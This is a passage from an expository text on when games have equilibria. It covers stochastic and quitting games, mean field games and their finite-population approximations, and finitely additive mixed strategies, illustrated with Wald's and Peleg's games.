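The model also assumes that everyone bets alone. If everyone else had kept to the equilibrium, a group could have bought every number up to about 5,500 for some 55,000 kronor and taken the 100,000-kronor prize almost every time, because no one else could then have won with any of those numbers. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Learning to play* puts the cost in practice at only 25,000 kronor. Svenska Spel banned syndicates and limited each player to 60 kronor, but it closed the game after about three months. The Local's *Game stopped after cheat allegations* records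 that the closure followed a newspaper report that organised groups were winning up to 90,000 kronor at a time.

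## Do equilibria exist when the situation changes as agents act?

The players of the Swedish lottery faced the same game every day, whatever they had done the day before. Often, though, today's choices determine which game comes next. Suppose two people fish in the same lake. Each year, each can fish moderately for a payoff of 2 or overfish for a payoff of 3, but if anyone overfishes, the lake will be empty from the next year on and both will get 0. If both value next year's payoff at δ times the same payoff now, fishing moderately every year is worth 2/(1 − δ) to each as long as the other does the same, while overfishing is worth 3. Both fishing moderately is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3. Both overfishing is also an equilibrium, because if one person overfishes, the lake will be empty the next year whatever the other does.

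Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which the situation changes as agents act, in 1953. A stochastic game has a set of states, such as "full" and "empty". In each state, the agents' choices determine their payoffs and the probability of moving to each state next.

### When later payoffs count for less

An equilibrium always exists if payoffs are discounted, as in the lake example, and there are finitely many players, states and options. In *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*, Munk and Solan credit this result to Fink and Takahashi, who in 1964 extended Shapley's theorem for two-player zero-sum games. The equilibrium strategies are stationary, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends only on the current state.

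One can prove that an equilibrium in stationary strategies exists by the same method as Nash's theorem. A stationary strategy gives a probability for each option in each state, so with finitely many states the lists of strategies form a compact, convex set. Discounting makes payoffs continuous. If each round counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, the rounds after the hundredth carry less than 0.003 per cent of the total weight, so small changes in the probabilities cannot add up to a large change in payoff. An agent's best replies are the strategies that use only the highest-value options in each state, counting both the immediate payoff and the states they lead to. Any mixture of such strategies has the same property, so the set of best replies is convex, and Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium.

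The result can fail with a continuum of states, such as every possible size of the fish stock. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, gave two examples with finitely many players and options. In the first, the players' choices fully determine the next state, as in most early economic models of this kind, yet the game has no stationary equilibrium, even approximately. Levy's discussion paper *A Discounted Stochastic Game with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* shows that such a failure can survive small changes to the payoffs, the transitions and the discount factor. Andrew McLennan later found a mistake in one of the two published examples, and Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, replaced it with one in which the next state is random.

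### When the far future counts in full

Discount factors are hard to know, so game theorists also look for strategies that work for all sufficiently patient agents. A uniform ε-equilibrium is a list of strategies that is an ε-equilibrium whenever the discount factor is close enough to 1 or the finite number of rounds is large enough. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game has one for every ε above 0, and Nicolas Vieille extended this to all finite two-player stochastic games in 2000.

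A three-player game from János Flesch and colleagues, described in Solan's *Uniform Equilibrium*, shows why a third player makes the problem harder. In each round, each player chooses to continue or quit. As soon as anyone quits, the game ends with the payoffs below.

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Only player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
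| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If payoffs are discounted by 1 per cent per round, there is a stationary equilibrium in which each player quits with a probability of about 0.96 per cent in every round. Without discounting, these strategies are not close to an equilibrium. Each player would get about 1.33 on average, but if one player switched to never quitting, that player would get about 1.5. This is because the other two are equally likely to end the game, and the player who never quits gets 3 if one of them ends it and 0 if the other does.

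No other fixed probabilities work either. If nobody ever quits, anyone can get 1 instead of 0 by quitting. If only player 1 sometimes quits, player 3 gets 0 and could get 1 by quitting too. The same problem arises if only player 2 or only player 3 sometimes quits. In the remaining cases, at least two players sometimes quit. Player 1 hopes that player 3 will quit and fears that player 2 will. Given the payoffs, player 1 is willing to quit only if player 2 quits more often than player 3, or if neither of them ever quits. Similarly, player 2 needs player 3 to quit more often than player 1, and player 3 needs player 1 to quit more often than player 2. These three conditions cannot all hold, and if only two players sometimes quit, the condition fails for one of them.

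The players can reach an equilibrium by taking turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in the first round, player 2 does so in the second and player 3 in the third, and the cycle repeats until somebody quits. Player 2 gets 3 if player 1 quits, 1 if player 2 quits and 0 if player 3 quits. In the first cycle, these outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With the remaining probability of 1/8, nobody quits and the cycle starts again. Player 2's expected payoff is therefore 3/2 + 1/4 plus an eighth of itself, which makes it 2. The same calculation gives 1 each for players 1 and 3, so the expected payoffs at the start are (1, 2, 1). If player 1 continues in the first round, it is player 2's turn, and the expected payoffs become (1, 1, 2). Player 1 therefore gets 1 whether quitting or continuing. In the first round, player 2 would get 1/2 on average by quitting and gets 2 by waiting, while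 player 3 gets 1 either way. The same is true of every later round, with the roles rotated, so nobody can gain by deviating.

Solan proved in 1999 that every finite three-player absorbing game has a uniform ε-equilibrium. In an absorbing game, play can leave only one of the states, as in the quitting game. With four players, a cycle like the one above need not exist. Solan and Vieille constructed a four-player game that has no equilibrium of the kind used in earlier proofs, in which players choose actions with nearly fixed probabilities and punish anyone who deviates.

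In 2026 it was still unknown whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform ε-equilibrium. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, calls this "a foundational open problem in game theory". The theorem on repeated games with long-run payoffs doesn't settle it, because it assumes that no finite number of rounds affects the payoffs, whereas a single round can determine them in a quitting game.

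The known cases beyond two players are special:

- **Perfect information.** An equilibrium exists if the players move one at a time and see every earlier move.
- **Ending the game together.** Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, cover a new class of absorbing games that pay nothing until they end and something positive afterwards. One example is a game that ends only if at least two players quit in the same round. The theorem does not cover ordinary quitting games, which one player can end alone.
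- **Stopping games.** Here the players decide when to stop while news keeps arriving. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) proves that an ε-equilibrium always exists for three players. For more players, the proof needs an extra condition, roughly that each round's news is as unpredictable as a number drawn from a continuous range.

Every finite stochastic game has an approximate equilibrium if a device can send each player a private message in every round. This is a correlated equilibrium in which the device draws its random messages as the game goes on. In some classes of games, including all quitting games, a public random signal is enough.

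Neyman also shows how a uniform equilibrium would help agents who are unsure of one another's patience. If a game has one, then for any ε, finitely many lists of strategies are enough to cover every way the players might weigh the future, provided that no player gives a later round more weight than an earlier one. Neyman's example is climate policy, where countries disagree about how much future damage should count.

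### A crowd in motion

With thousands of agents, each of whom has a changing position of its own, a stochastic game has far too many states to solve directly. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, developed mean field games for this case in the mid-2000s. As with the commuters and their two bridges, each agent responds only to the distribution of the others, but that distribution now moves over time. A mean field equilibrium closes a loop:

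1. Guess how the population's distribution will move.
2. Find one agent's best behaviour against this guess. The agent is too small to affect the distribution.
3. Work out how the population would move if everyone behaved in this way. If the result matches the guess, it is an equilibrium.

Suppose each agent has a position x on a line and chooses its speed a. Until a final time T, it incurs a penalty for moving fast and for being far from the population's average position m, at a rate of a²/2 + (x − m)²/2 per unit of time.

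Guess that m stays constant. An agent's lowest remaining cost at time t then has the form k(t)(x − m)²/2. Moving at speed a for a short time dt costs (a²/2)dt and changes the remaining cost by k(x − m)a dt. The sum is lowest when a = −k(x − m). Substituting this speed back into the costs shows that k must satisfy k′ = k² − 1. Since k must be 0 at the final time, k = tanh(T − t), and so

a = −tanh(T − t)(x − m).

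Every agent steers towards the average, but less strongly as the end approaches, because there is less time left to benefit. If T is 2, an agent that starts 10 units away ends about 2.7 units away. The average of x − m over the population is zero, so the average speed is also zero and m stays constant, as guessed.

A wrong guess about the average would not come true. If the average starts at 0 but everyone expects it to be 1 throughout, they will all steer towards 1, but the average will have reached only about 0.73 by time 2.

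This game has no other equilibrium. Going slightly faster now shifts all of an agent's later positions, so its best speed is minus the sum of its distances from the average over the remaining time, with distances to the left counted as negative. If the guess is correct, these distances cancel out across the population at every moment, so the average speed is zero and m must be constant.

We generally cannot solve the loop by hand, and existence proofs use a fixed-point theorem. Each guess is a whole path of distributions, and the space of such paths has infinitely many dimensions, so Brouwer's theorem is not enough. If each guess has one best reply, the usual tool is Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to compact, convex sets of infinite dimension. If a guess may have several best replies, proofs use Fan and Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem instead.

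Uniqueness needs a further condition, and the most common one is Lasry–Lions monotonicity, which roughly means that agents prefer to spread out. Let F(x, μ) be the cost of being at place x when the crowd's distribution is μ, and suppose that the cost of moving doesn't depend on the crowd. If there were two equilibria, with crowds μ and ν, nobody in either could gain by behaving as in the other. Adding these two conditions cancels the costs of moving and leaves

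sum of [F(x, μ) − F(x, ν)] × [μ(x) − ν(x)] ≤ 0

over all places and times. But if every place costs more when more agents are there, each term is positive wherever the two crowds differ, so they cannot differ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails for the agents who steer towards their average, since they want to gather, but their equilibrium is unique because the game is linear-quadratic, meaning that positions respond linearly to choices and costs are quadratic.

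Games in which agents want to gather can also have several equilibria. Suppose each agent starts at 0, moves at velocity a for one unit of time, and receives x·tanh(2m) − a²/2, where x is its final position and m is the average final position. The first term rewards being on the same side as the crowd. The best velocity is tanh(2m), so an equilibrium requires m = tanh(2m), which has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.96. If we start with a guess of m = 0.1 and repeatedly replace m with tanh(2m), we get 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and so on, moving away from the equilibrium at 0 and towards the one at 0.96.

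### From the infinite crowd to a finite one

A mean field equilibrium is useful mainly if it approximates what happens in a finite population. Suppose n agents all use the strategy from a mean field equilibrium, and random shocks affect each agent independently. The shocks don't cancel out exactly, as they would in an infinite population, so the distribution of agents differs from its predicted path by an amount that typically shrinks like 1/√n. In the classical result of Huang, Malhamé and Caines, the most an agent can gain by deviating is also of order 1/√n, so quadrupling the population halves the bound.

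Such bounds usually apply to an average over agents' starting positions, so a few agents who start in unusual places might still gain a lot. In *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, Djete and Touzi (2026) prove that the possible gain becomes small for all agents at once, wherever they start, if the game responds smoothly enough to changes in the population. Under a weaker and more common condition, their bound covers only agents who start within a certain distance of the centre, but this distance grows with n, so the bound eventually covers almost everyone.

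The approximation can fail completely if agents don't know how their situation will change and prepare for the worst case. Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches*, proves with a fixed-point argument that a mean field equilibrium still exists in such a model. But Wang also constructs a game in which an agent can always gain at least

(γκ − 1)/(1 − γ)

by deviating from it, however many agents there are. Here γ is the discount factor and κ is a parameter of the game that is greater than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 1.2, the gain is at least 0.8. The infinite model holds the population's distribution fixed when it looks for an agent's worst case. In the finite game, the worst case can also include changes in how the other agents move, and these can shift the distribution permanently. If one assumes that such shifts disappear as the population grows, the mean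 field equilibrium is again approximately stable, and under stronger assumptions the error is of order n^(−1/2).

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*, avoid the problem in a different model by letting each agent's strategy depend on the population's current distribution as well as the agent's own state. Every mean field equilibrium whose strategies vary continuously is then an ε-equilibrium for large populations, and limits of finite-population equilibria are mean field equilibria.

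Conversely, some mean field equilibria are not close to any exact equilibrium of a large finite game, as Cecchin and Dianetti (2026) show in *Convergence for Linear Quadratic Potential Mean Field Games*. They study games in which random shocks affect every agent, costs are quadratic apart from a general function of the average position, and the mean field game has a potential. The finite game has exactly one equilibrium once the population is large enough, although the mean field game may have several. As n grows, the average position in the finite equilibrium approaches a path with the lowest potential, so mean field equilibria that don't minimise the potential are not limits of the finite equilibria.

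Their method also covers rewards like x·tanh(2m). The potential of a crowd that moves steadily to m is then m²/2 − ½ ln cosh(2m), which is lowest at ±0.96 and has a peak at 0. The outcome in which nobody steers either way is therefore a mean field equilibrium, and an ε-equilibrium of a large finite game, but it is not the limit of exact equilibria. In a finite crowd, random shocks push the average slightly to one side, and agents who see this have a reason to steer the same way. By symmetry, a large crowd ends up near 0.96 or −0.96 with equal probability.

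A finite game can also have equilibria that the infinite one lacks. Graber (2025), in *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium*, describes games with only one mean field equilibrium but several equilibria when the number of agents is finite. For example, suppose again that everyone starts at 0 and incurs a penalty of a²/2 for moving at velocity a for one unit of time. Each agent also incurs a final penalty equal to its position multiplied by the average of the cubes of the others' positions, so it wants to be on the opposite side from them. In the infinite game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to stay at 0. Ten agents have another, in which five go to 3 and five go to −3. An agent at 3 faces four others at 3 and five at −3, so the average cube is −27/9 = −3, and its best reply is to go to 3. With 82 agents, the two halves go to 9 and −9. These equilibria move further from the infinite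 one as the population grows, because cubing the positions makes each agent's influence on the others grow instead of shrink.

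## Can a different idea of randomising give every game an equilibrium?

Wald's "larger number wins" game, the Sion–Wolfe game and Peleg's game have no equilibrium, even if players randomise. Most researchers have responded by looking for conditions on options and payoffs that rule out such games. Khan and colleagues instead changed the definition of a mixed strategy. They proved in 2026 that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, whatever the number of players and options, if players may randomise with finitely additive probabilities.

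### Picking any whole number

In ordinary probability, we cannot pick a whole number at random so that every number is equally likely. If each number had the same positive probability, the probabilities of enough numbers would add up to more than 1. If each had probability 0, the probabilities would add up to 0, although some number must come up.

The second half of this argument adds up infinitely many probabilities. Ordinary probability allows this because it is countably additive, meaning that probabilities add up over an endless list of separate events. A finitely additive probability need only add up over finitely many separate events. Each number can then have probability 0 while all the numbers together have probability 1. For example, the even numbers can have probability 1/2 and the multiples of ten 1/10.

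We can build such a probability by picking evenly from the numbers 1 to N and letting N grow. The share of even numbers approaches 1/2, but the share of numbers that start with the digit 1 keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9. Many finitely additive probabilities therefore fit the description, and they assign different values to sets like this one.

*Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2023) reports that the statistician Bruno de Finetti objected to countable additivity because it allows an even choice among ten numbers, or among the points on a line segment, but not among all whole numbers.

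Such a lottery is useful in games because its result is certain to exceed any number we name. Similarly, the result of a lottery over the numbers from 0 to 1 can be certain to fall between 0.99 and 1, between 0.999 and 1, and so on, but never on 1 itself. Khan and colleagues describe this as choosing "just under" 1. Countable additivity makes this impossible, because the intervals shrink to nothing and their probabilities would have to shrink to 0.

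### Nash's theorem on larger and larger games

In the 2026 theorem, each player has a finitely additive lottery over their options. The players are independent in the sense that, for any finite group of them, the probability that each member chooses from a given set is the product of the separate probabilities. A joint probability extends these products to every set of outcomes. At least one extension always exists, and often many do. An equilibrium is a joint probability of this kind under which no player can gain by switching to a definite choice.

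For finitely many players, the proof has three steps:

1. **Solve finite games.** Give each player only finitely many of their options. Nash's theorem provides an equilibrium. Keep adding options so that every option is eventually included. No sequence of finite sets can include every point of a line segment, so the proof uses a more general kind of limit that runs over all finite sets of options.
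2. **Take a limit.** A finitely additive probability is a huge list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each set of outcomes. The set of all such lists is compact, so the equilibria of the finite games have a limit. The limit is still finitely additive, because that rule only ever involves finitely many of the numbers at a time. Countable additivity involves infinitely many at once, and the limit can lose it.
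3. **Check for gains.** The probability of every event approaches its limit, and therefore so does the average of every bounded payoff, however much the payoff jumps. If a player could gain 0.1 in the limit by switching to some option, they could also gain in a finite game that includes this option, which is impossible because the players in that game are in equilibrium.

Even the sequence of lotteries "certainly 1", "certainly 2", "certainly 3" and so on, which approaches no ordinary lottery, has finitely additive limits. When there are infinitely many players, each finite game also includes only finitely many of the players, and the others stay at a default option.

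Payoffs must be bounded, because otherwise a lottery could have an infinite average payoff. If each player's set of options is compact and payoffs are continuous, every finitely additive equilibrium gives the same payoffs as some ordinary equilibrium. If a game has ordinary ε-equilibria for every ε above 0, their limits as ε shrinks to 0 include an exact finitely additive equilibrium.

### Just under and just over

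Khan and colleagues give the example of two shops on a road that runs from 0 to 1. Customers live evenly along the road and go to the nearer shop. Licences restrict the first shop to places from 0 to 0.8 and the second to places from 0.8 to 1. The second shop does best at 0.8. The first shop then gains by moving closer to 0.8, but loses customers if it gets there. At 0.79 it gets 79.5 per cent of them, but at 0.8 the two shops split them equally. It therefore has no best place, and the game has no ordinary equilibrium.

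In the finitely additive equilibrium, the first shop is just under 0.8 and gets 80 per cent of the customers, while the second is at 0.8 and gets 20 per cent. An ordinary limit would put both shops at 0.8 and lose track of which one is on the left.

In the Sion–Wolfe game, the finitely additive equilibria also differ in who is closer to 1/2. The attacker averages 2/5 if both players can get equally close and 1/3 if the defender can get closer, so a two-player zero-sum game can now have equilibria with different payoffs. Khan and colleagues conclude that a game on a line segment is not fully specified until the modeller says which large finite games it represents.

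They therefore favour a narrower class of equilibria, the limits of equilibria or ε-equilibria of finite games. They narrow it further by first repeatedly removing weakly dominated options from the finite games until none remain. An option is weakly dominated if it is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Equilibria in both classes always exist.

For example, suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. Both get nothing if either chooses 0, and otherwise each does best by choosing half the other's number. The only ordinary equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Choosing 0 is weakly dominated, because any other number is at least as good and sometimes better. In the narrower class, both players choose a number just over 0.

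The finite games should also eventually include every option. In the game where choosing 0 pays 2 and choosing any other number pays that number, grids that always leave out 0 lead to the absurd solution of choosing 1. A limit over all finite sets of options avoids this.

### Who names the larger number?

Suppose both players in Wald's game use lotteries whose results are certain to exceed any number we name. A player who switched to a definite number would be certain to lose. Losing is the worst possible result, so neither player can gain by switching, and the lotteries are in equilibrium.

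But the separate lotteries don't determine the probability that the first player's number is the larger one. Depending on the joint probability, the first player's average payoff can be anything from −1 to 1. When each player has finitely many numbers, both name the largest they have. The player with the larger number wins, and they tie if the numbers are equal. The limits of these finite games therefore have only three possible payoffs for the first player, 1, 0 and −1. Khan and colleagues interpret these as one player being better than the other at naming large numbers, or both being equally good.

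In one of these equilibria, the first player is certain to lose. It still counts as an equilibrium because the definition requires only that no switch to a definite choice would help. In a finite game that is enough, since a mixture can't do better than the best choice in it. Here, a switch to another finitely additive lottery has no definite payoff unless we specify how the new lottery combines with the other player's. Khan and colleagues argue that the finite games provide this information. But the rules of Wald's game don't specify which finite games to use, so the theorem guarantees an equilibrium without predicting who wins.

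Wald's game also shows the problem with the first attempt to use finitely additive strategies. Suppose we calculate each player's payoff by fixing their own number and averaging over the other player's. The fixed number is certain to lose, so both players average −1, even though their payoffs always add up to zero.

The order of averaging can matter with finitely additive probabilities, whereas with ordinary probabilities it makes no difference, a result known as Fubini's theorem. In 1950 the mathematician Samuel Karlin claimed that every two-player zero-sum game on a line segment has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies if its payoffs are bounded and measurable. According to Khan and colleagues, Yanovskaya showed in 1970 that Karlin had implicitly relied on Fubini's theorem. Khan and colleagues constructed a game in which Karlin's method gives both players −1.

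Other attempts ran into different problems:

- **Restricting the games.** Several researchers looked for conditions under which the order of averaging doesn't matter. *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2012) credits Marinacci with such an existence theorem in 1997, and with connecting it to ordinary ε-equilibria. But Harris, Stinchcombe and Zame showed in 2005 that the games that meet this kind of condition are essentially those with compact options and continuous payoffs, which Glicksberg's theorem already covers.
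- **Using two averages.** Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva valued equilibrium play by the highest average that fits the players' lotteries, and deviations by the lowest. Under this rule, both players in Wald's game count as winners, and two firms that compete on price can each earn a monopolist's profit.
- **Adding a rule for jumps.** Stinchcombe (2005) had already taken limits over finite sets that eventually include every option. But the finitely additive version of this approach used extra correlation between the players to set payoffs where they jump, and the correlation could be different for equilibrium play and for deviations.

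### A solution to Peleg's game

We can derive an equilibrium of Peleg's game from the definitions of the 2026 theorem. In that game, choosing 1 pays 1 if finitely many players choose 1 and −1 otherwise, and choosing 0 pays 0. Let every player toss a fair coin. No finite group of players can affect whether finitely many choose 1, so independence within finite groups leaves the probability of this event open. There are two simple ways to fill the gap:

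- **Finitely many 1s.** Let the first N players toss coins while everyone else chooses 0, and let N grow. At every stage it is certain that only finitely many players choose 1, so this is also certain in the limit. Any finite group still tosses independent fair coins once N is large enough.
- **Infinitely many 1s.** Let everyone toss a coin in the ordinary way. It is then certain that infinitely many players choose 1.

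The equal-weight average of these two joint probabilities is an equilibrium. The choices of any finite group of players are still distributed like independent fair coin tosses, because they are under both original probabilities, but the probability that finitely many players choose 1 is now 1/2. Choosing 1 therefore has an expected payoff of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, the same as choosing 0, so no player can gain by switching.

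It is doubtful that the players are still independent in Nash's sense, which requires them to act without collaborating or communicating. With finitely many players, the new definition of independence agrees with the usual one. With infinitely many, ordinary probability extends independence from finite groups to all events, which leads to the 0–1 law, but a finitely additive probability need not do so. The players in this solution behave as if an extra coin toss had decided whether only finitely many of them would choose 1, although none of them tosses that coin and no finite group's choices reveal the result.

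The solution is also not a limit of ordinary independent play. Under ordinary independent lotteries, the probability that only finitely many players choose 1 is always 0 or 1, so it is also 0 or 1 in any limit of them. The solution gives this event a probability strictly between 0 and 1. It technically meets the new definition, but it relies on the kind of coordination that Nash excluded.

Peleg's game has another finitely additive equilibrium without this defect. Suppose the first N players choose 1 and everyone else chooses 0, and let N grow. In the limit, each player is certain to choose 1, and it is also certain that only finitely many players do. Each gets 1 and would get 0 by switching. Both certainties carry over from the finite games, in which all N players choose 1 and get 1, although they sound contradictory together. If the players after the first N choose 1 instead, the limit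 is an equilibrium in which each player chooses 0 and gets 0.

### Letting the players coordinate

If hidden coordination is acceptable, one can instead use correlated equilibrium, which allows coordination explicitly. *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Schmeidler, 1989) extends Aumann's idea to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

Ordinary probability is enough for Peleg's game. A mediator tosses a fair coin. If it shows heads, the mediator draws a whole number K, where the probability that K is at least n is 1/n, and asks players 1 to K to choose 1 and everyone else to choose 0. If it shows tails, the mediator decides independently for each player, asking player n to choose 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. If everyone obeys, finitely many players choose 1 after heads and infinitely many after tails. The probability that player n is asked to choose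 1 is 1/n in both cases, so the request gives no information about the coin. Each player therefore expects a payoff of 0 from either choice and has no reason to disobey.

Wald's game has no correlated equilibrium in ordinary probabilities. Either player could ignore the instructions and name a number so large that it almost certainly wins. For neither to gain by doing this, both would need an average payoff close to 1, which is impossible because their payoffs add up to zero.

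According to Khan and colleagues, Hart and Schmeidler's theorem covers games with infinitely many players who each have finitely many options and bounded, measurable payoffs. Hart and Schmeidler also remarked, without proof, that a similar result holds for finitely additive correlated equilibria if the options are compact, but they thought such equilibria could be "quite unreasonable".

### The case for countable additivity

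One argument against merely finite additivity concerns betting. Suppose someone believes that a lottery is equally likely to produce any positive whole number. For each number n, they accept 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ in return for a promise to pay 1 if n comes up. Every deal looks favourable, because n has probability 0. Together the deals bring in 1/2, but the person must pay 1 whichever number comes up. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran used an argument of this kind to defend countable additivity.

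De Finetti had already objected in 1972 that arguments of this kind are circular, since combining infinitely many bets makes sense only if countable additivity holds. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that if infinite combinations of fair bets must never guarantee a loss, then even an ordinary lottery that picks a point evenly from a line segment is unacceptable. Each point has probability 0, so giving away a ticket that pays 1 if a particular point comes up counts as a fair bet, but someone who gives away a ticket for every point is certain to lose 1.

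Khan and colleagues think that how to settle the dispute depends on what the probabilities are used for. They argue that, in games, anyone who objects to finite additivity would have to explain why limits of finite games are the wrong guide.

A separate dispute concerns finitely additive weights for the agents in a large population. Nabil Al-Najjar's *Large Games and the Law of Large Numbers* (2008) replaced the continuum of players with an infinite list of players that has a finitely additive distribution. Any assignment of strategies to players is then allowed, measurable or not, and the law of large numbers holds exactly. Almost every set of choices drawn from a mixed equilibrium is itself a pure equilibrium. Tolvanen and Soultanis (2012), in *A correction to "Large games and the law of large numbers"*, found a mistake in the proof of one theorem and replaced the theorem with two slightly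 weaker versions.

By contrast, Khan, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling large societies*, argue that countable additivity is necessary for a large society to have equilibria that agree with those of large finite societies. Without it, even approximate equilibria may not exist unless one makes further assumptions. M. Ali Khan is an author of both this paper and the 2026 one, and their positions are compatible because the earlier paper is about the weights of agents and the later one is about the lotteries agents use.

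Stinchcombe (2018), in *Mislaid Pieces in Finitely Additive Population Games*, describes an example from this research. Each agent has a number t, and for any given number, all the population's weight is on agents whose t is larger. Choosing 0 gives a payoff of 0. Choosing 1 gives a payoff of 1 if at most half the population chooses it. Above one half, the payoff falls at a rate of t per unit of the share until it reaches −1. If at most half choose 1, every agent gets a full point more from 1 than from 0, so in an approximate equilibrium the share choosing 1 would have to be close to 1. If more than half choose 1, however slightly, all agents except a group of weight zero would get −1 from it, so the share would have to be close to 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the game has no approximate equilibrium.

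Stinchcombe replies that the model has left out some of the agents. Suppose the agents' numbers run up to some very large but definite limit. If they are evenly spread between N and N + 1, slightly more than half choose 1 in equilibrium, and everyone's payoff is close to 0. If a quarter of them are evenly spread from 1 to N and the rest from 1 to N², slightly more than half still choose 1. Of those who do, half get almost 1, and the other half get payoffs evenly spread between 0 and 1. In both populations, the share of agents numbered above any fixed t approaches 1 as N grows. The finitely additive description therefore loses details that affect the equilibrium.

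### What the 2026 theorem leaves open about crowds

The 2026 theorem applies to any infinite set of players, but for a continuum it can allow strange equilibria. In the example of commuters with two bridges, suppose every set of commuters has a weight, and a finite group chooses a bridge while everyone else stays on the south one. The group has weight zero, so the north bridge takes 20 minutes and each member of the group prefers it. In the limit over all finite groups, each commuter is certain to take the north bridge, yet the share who take it is certain to be 0. Nobody can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium, but it is useless for predicting traffic. In Schmeidler's equilibrium, half of the commuters take each bridge.

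Khan and colleagues say that they don't yet fully understand how their theorem relates to Schmeidler's. Their preliminary results use Mas-Colell's approach, which records how many agents have each kind of payoff and what they choose. In this approach, an ordinary equilibrium exists if the distribution of agents' characteristics is "near-tight", which means almost all of its weight lies as close as we like to a compact set.

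Only one of the two examples of finitely additive populations meets this condition. In the example from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, agent t gains 1/t − x by choosing the first option, so almost all agents have payoffs very close to −x. The condition holds, and there is an equilibrium in which practically everyone chooses the second option. In Stinchcombe's example, the payoffs become steeper without limit, and the condition fails.

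Ordinary weights can be extended to every set of agents in many ways. Khan and colleagues conjecture that these extensions correspond to different finitely additive equilibria with the same ordinary counterpart. They have also begun to study populations in which social media companies select the evidence each person sees, so agents no longer respond to the true distribution of behaviour.
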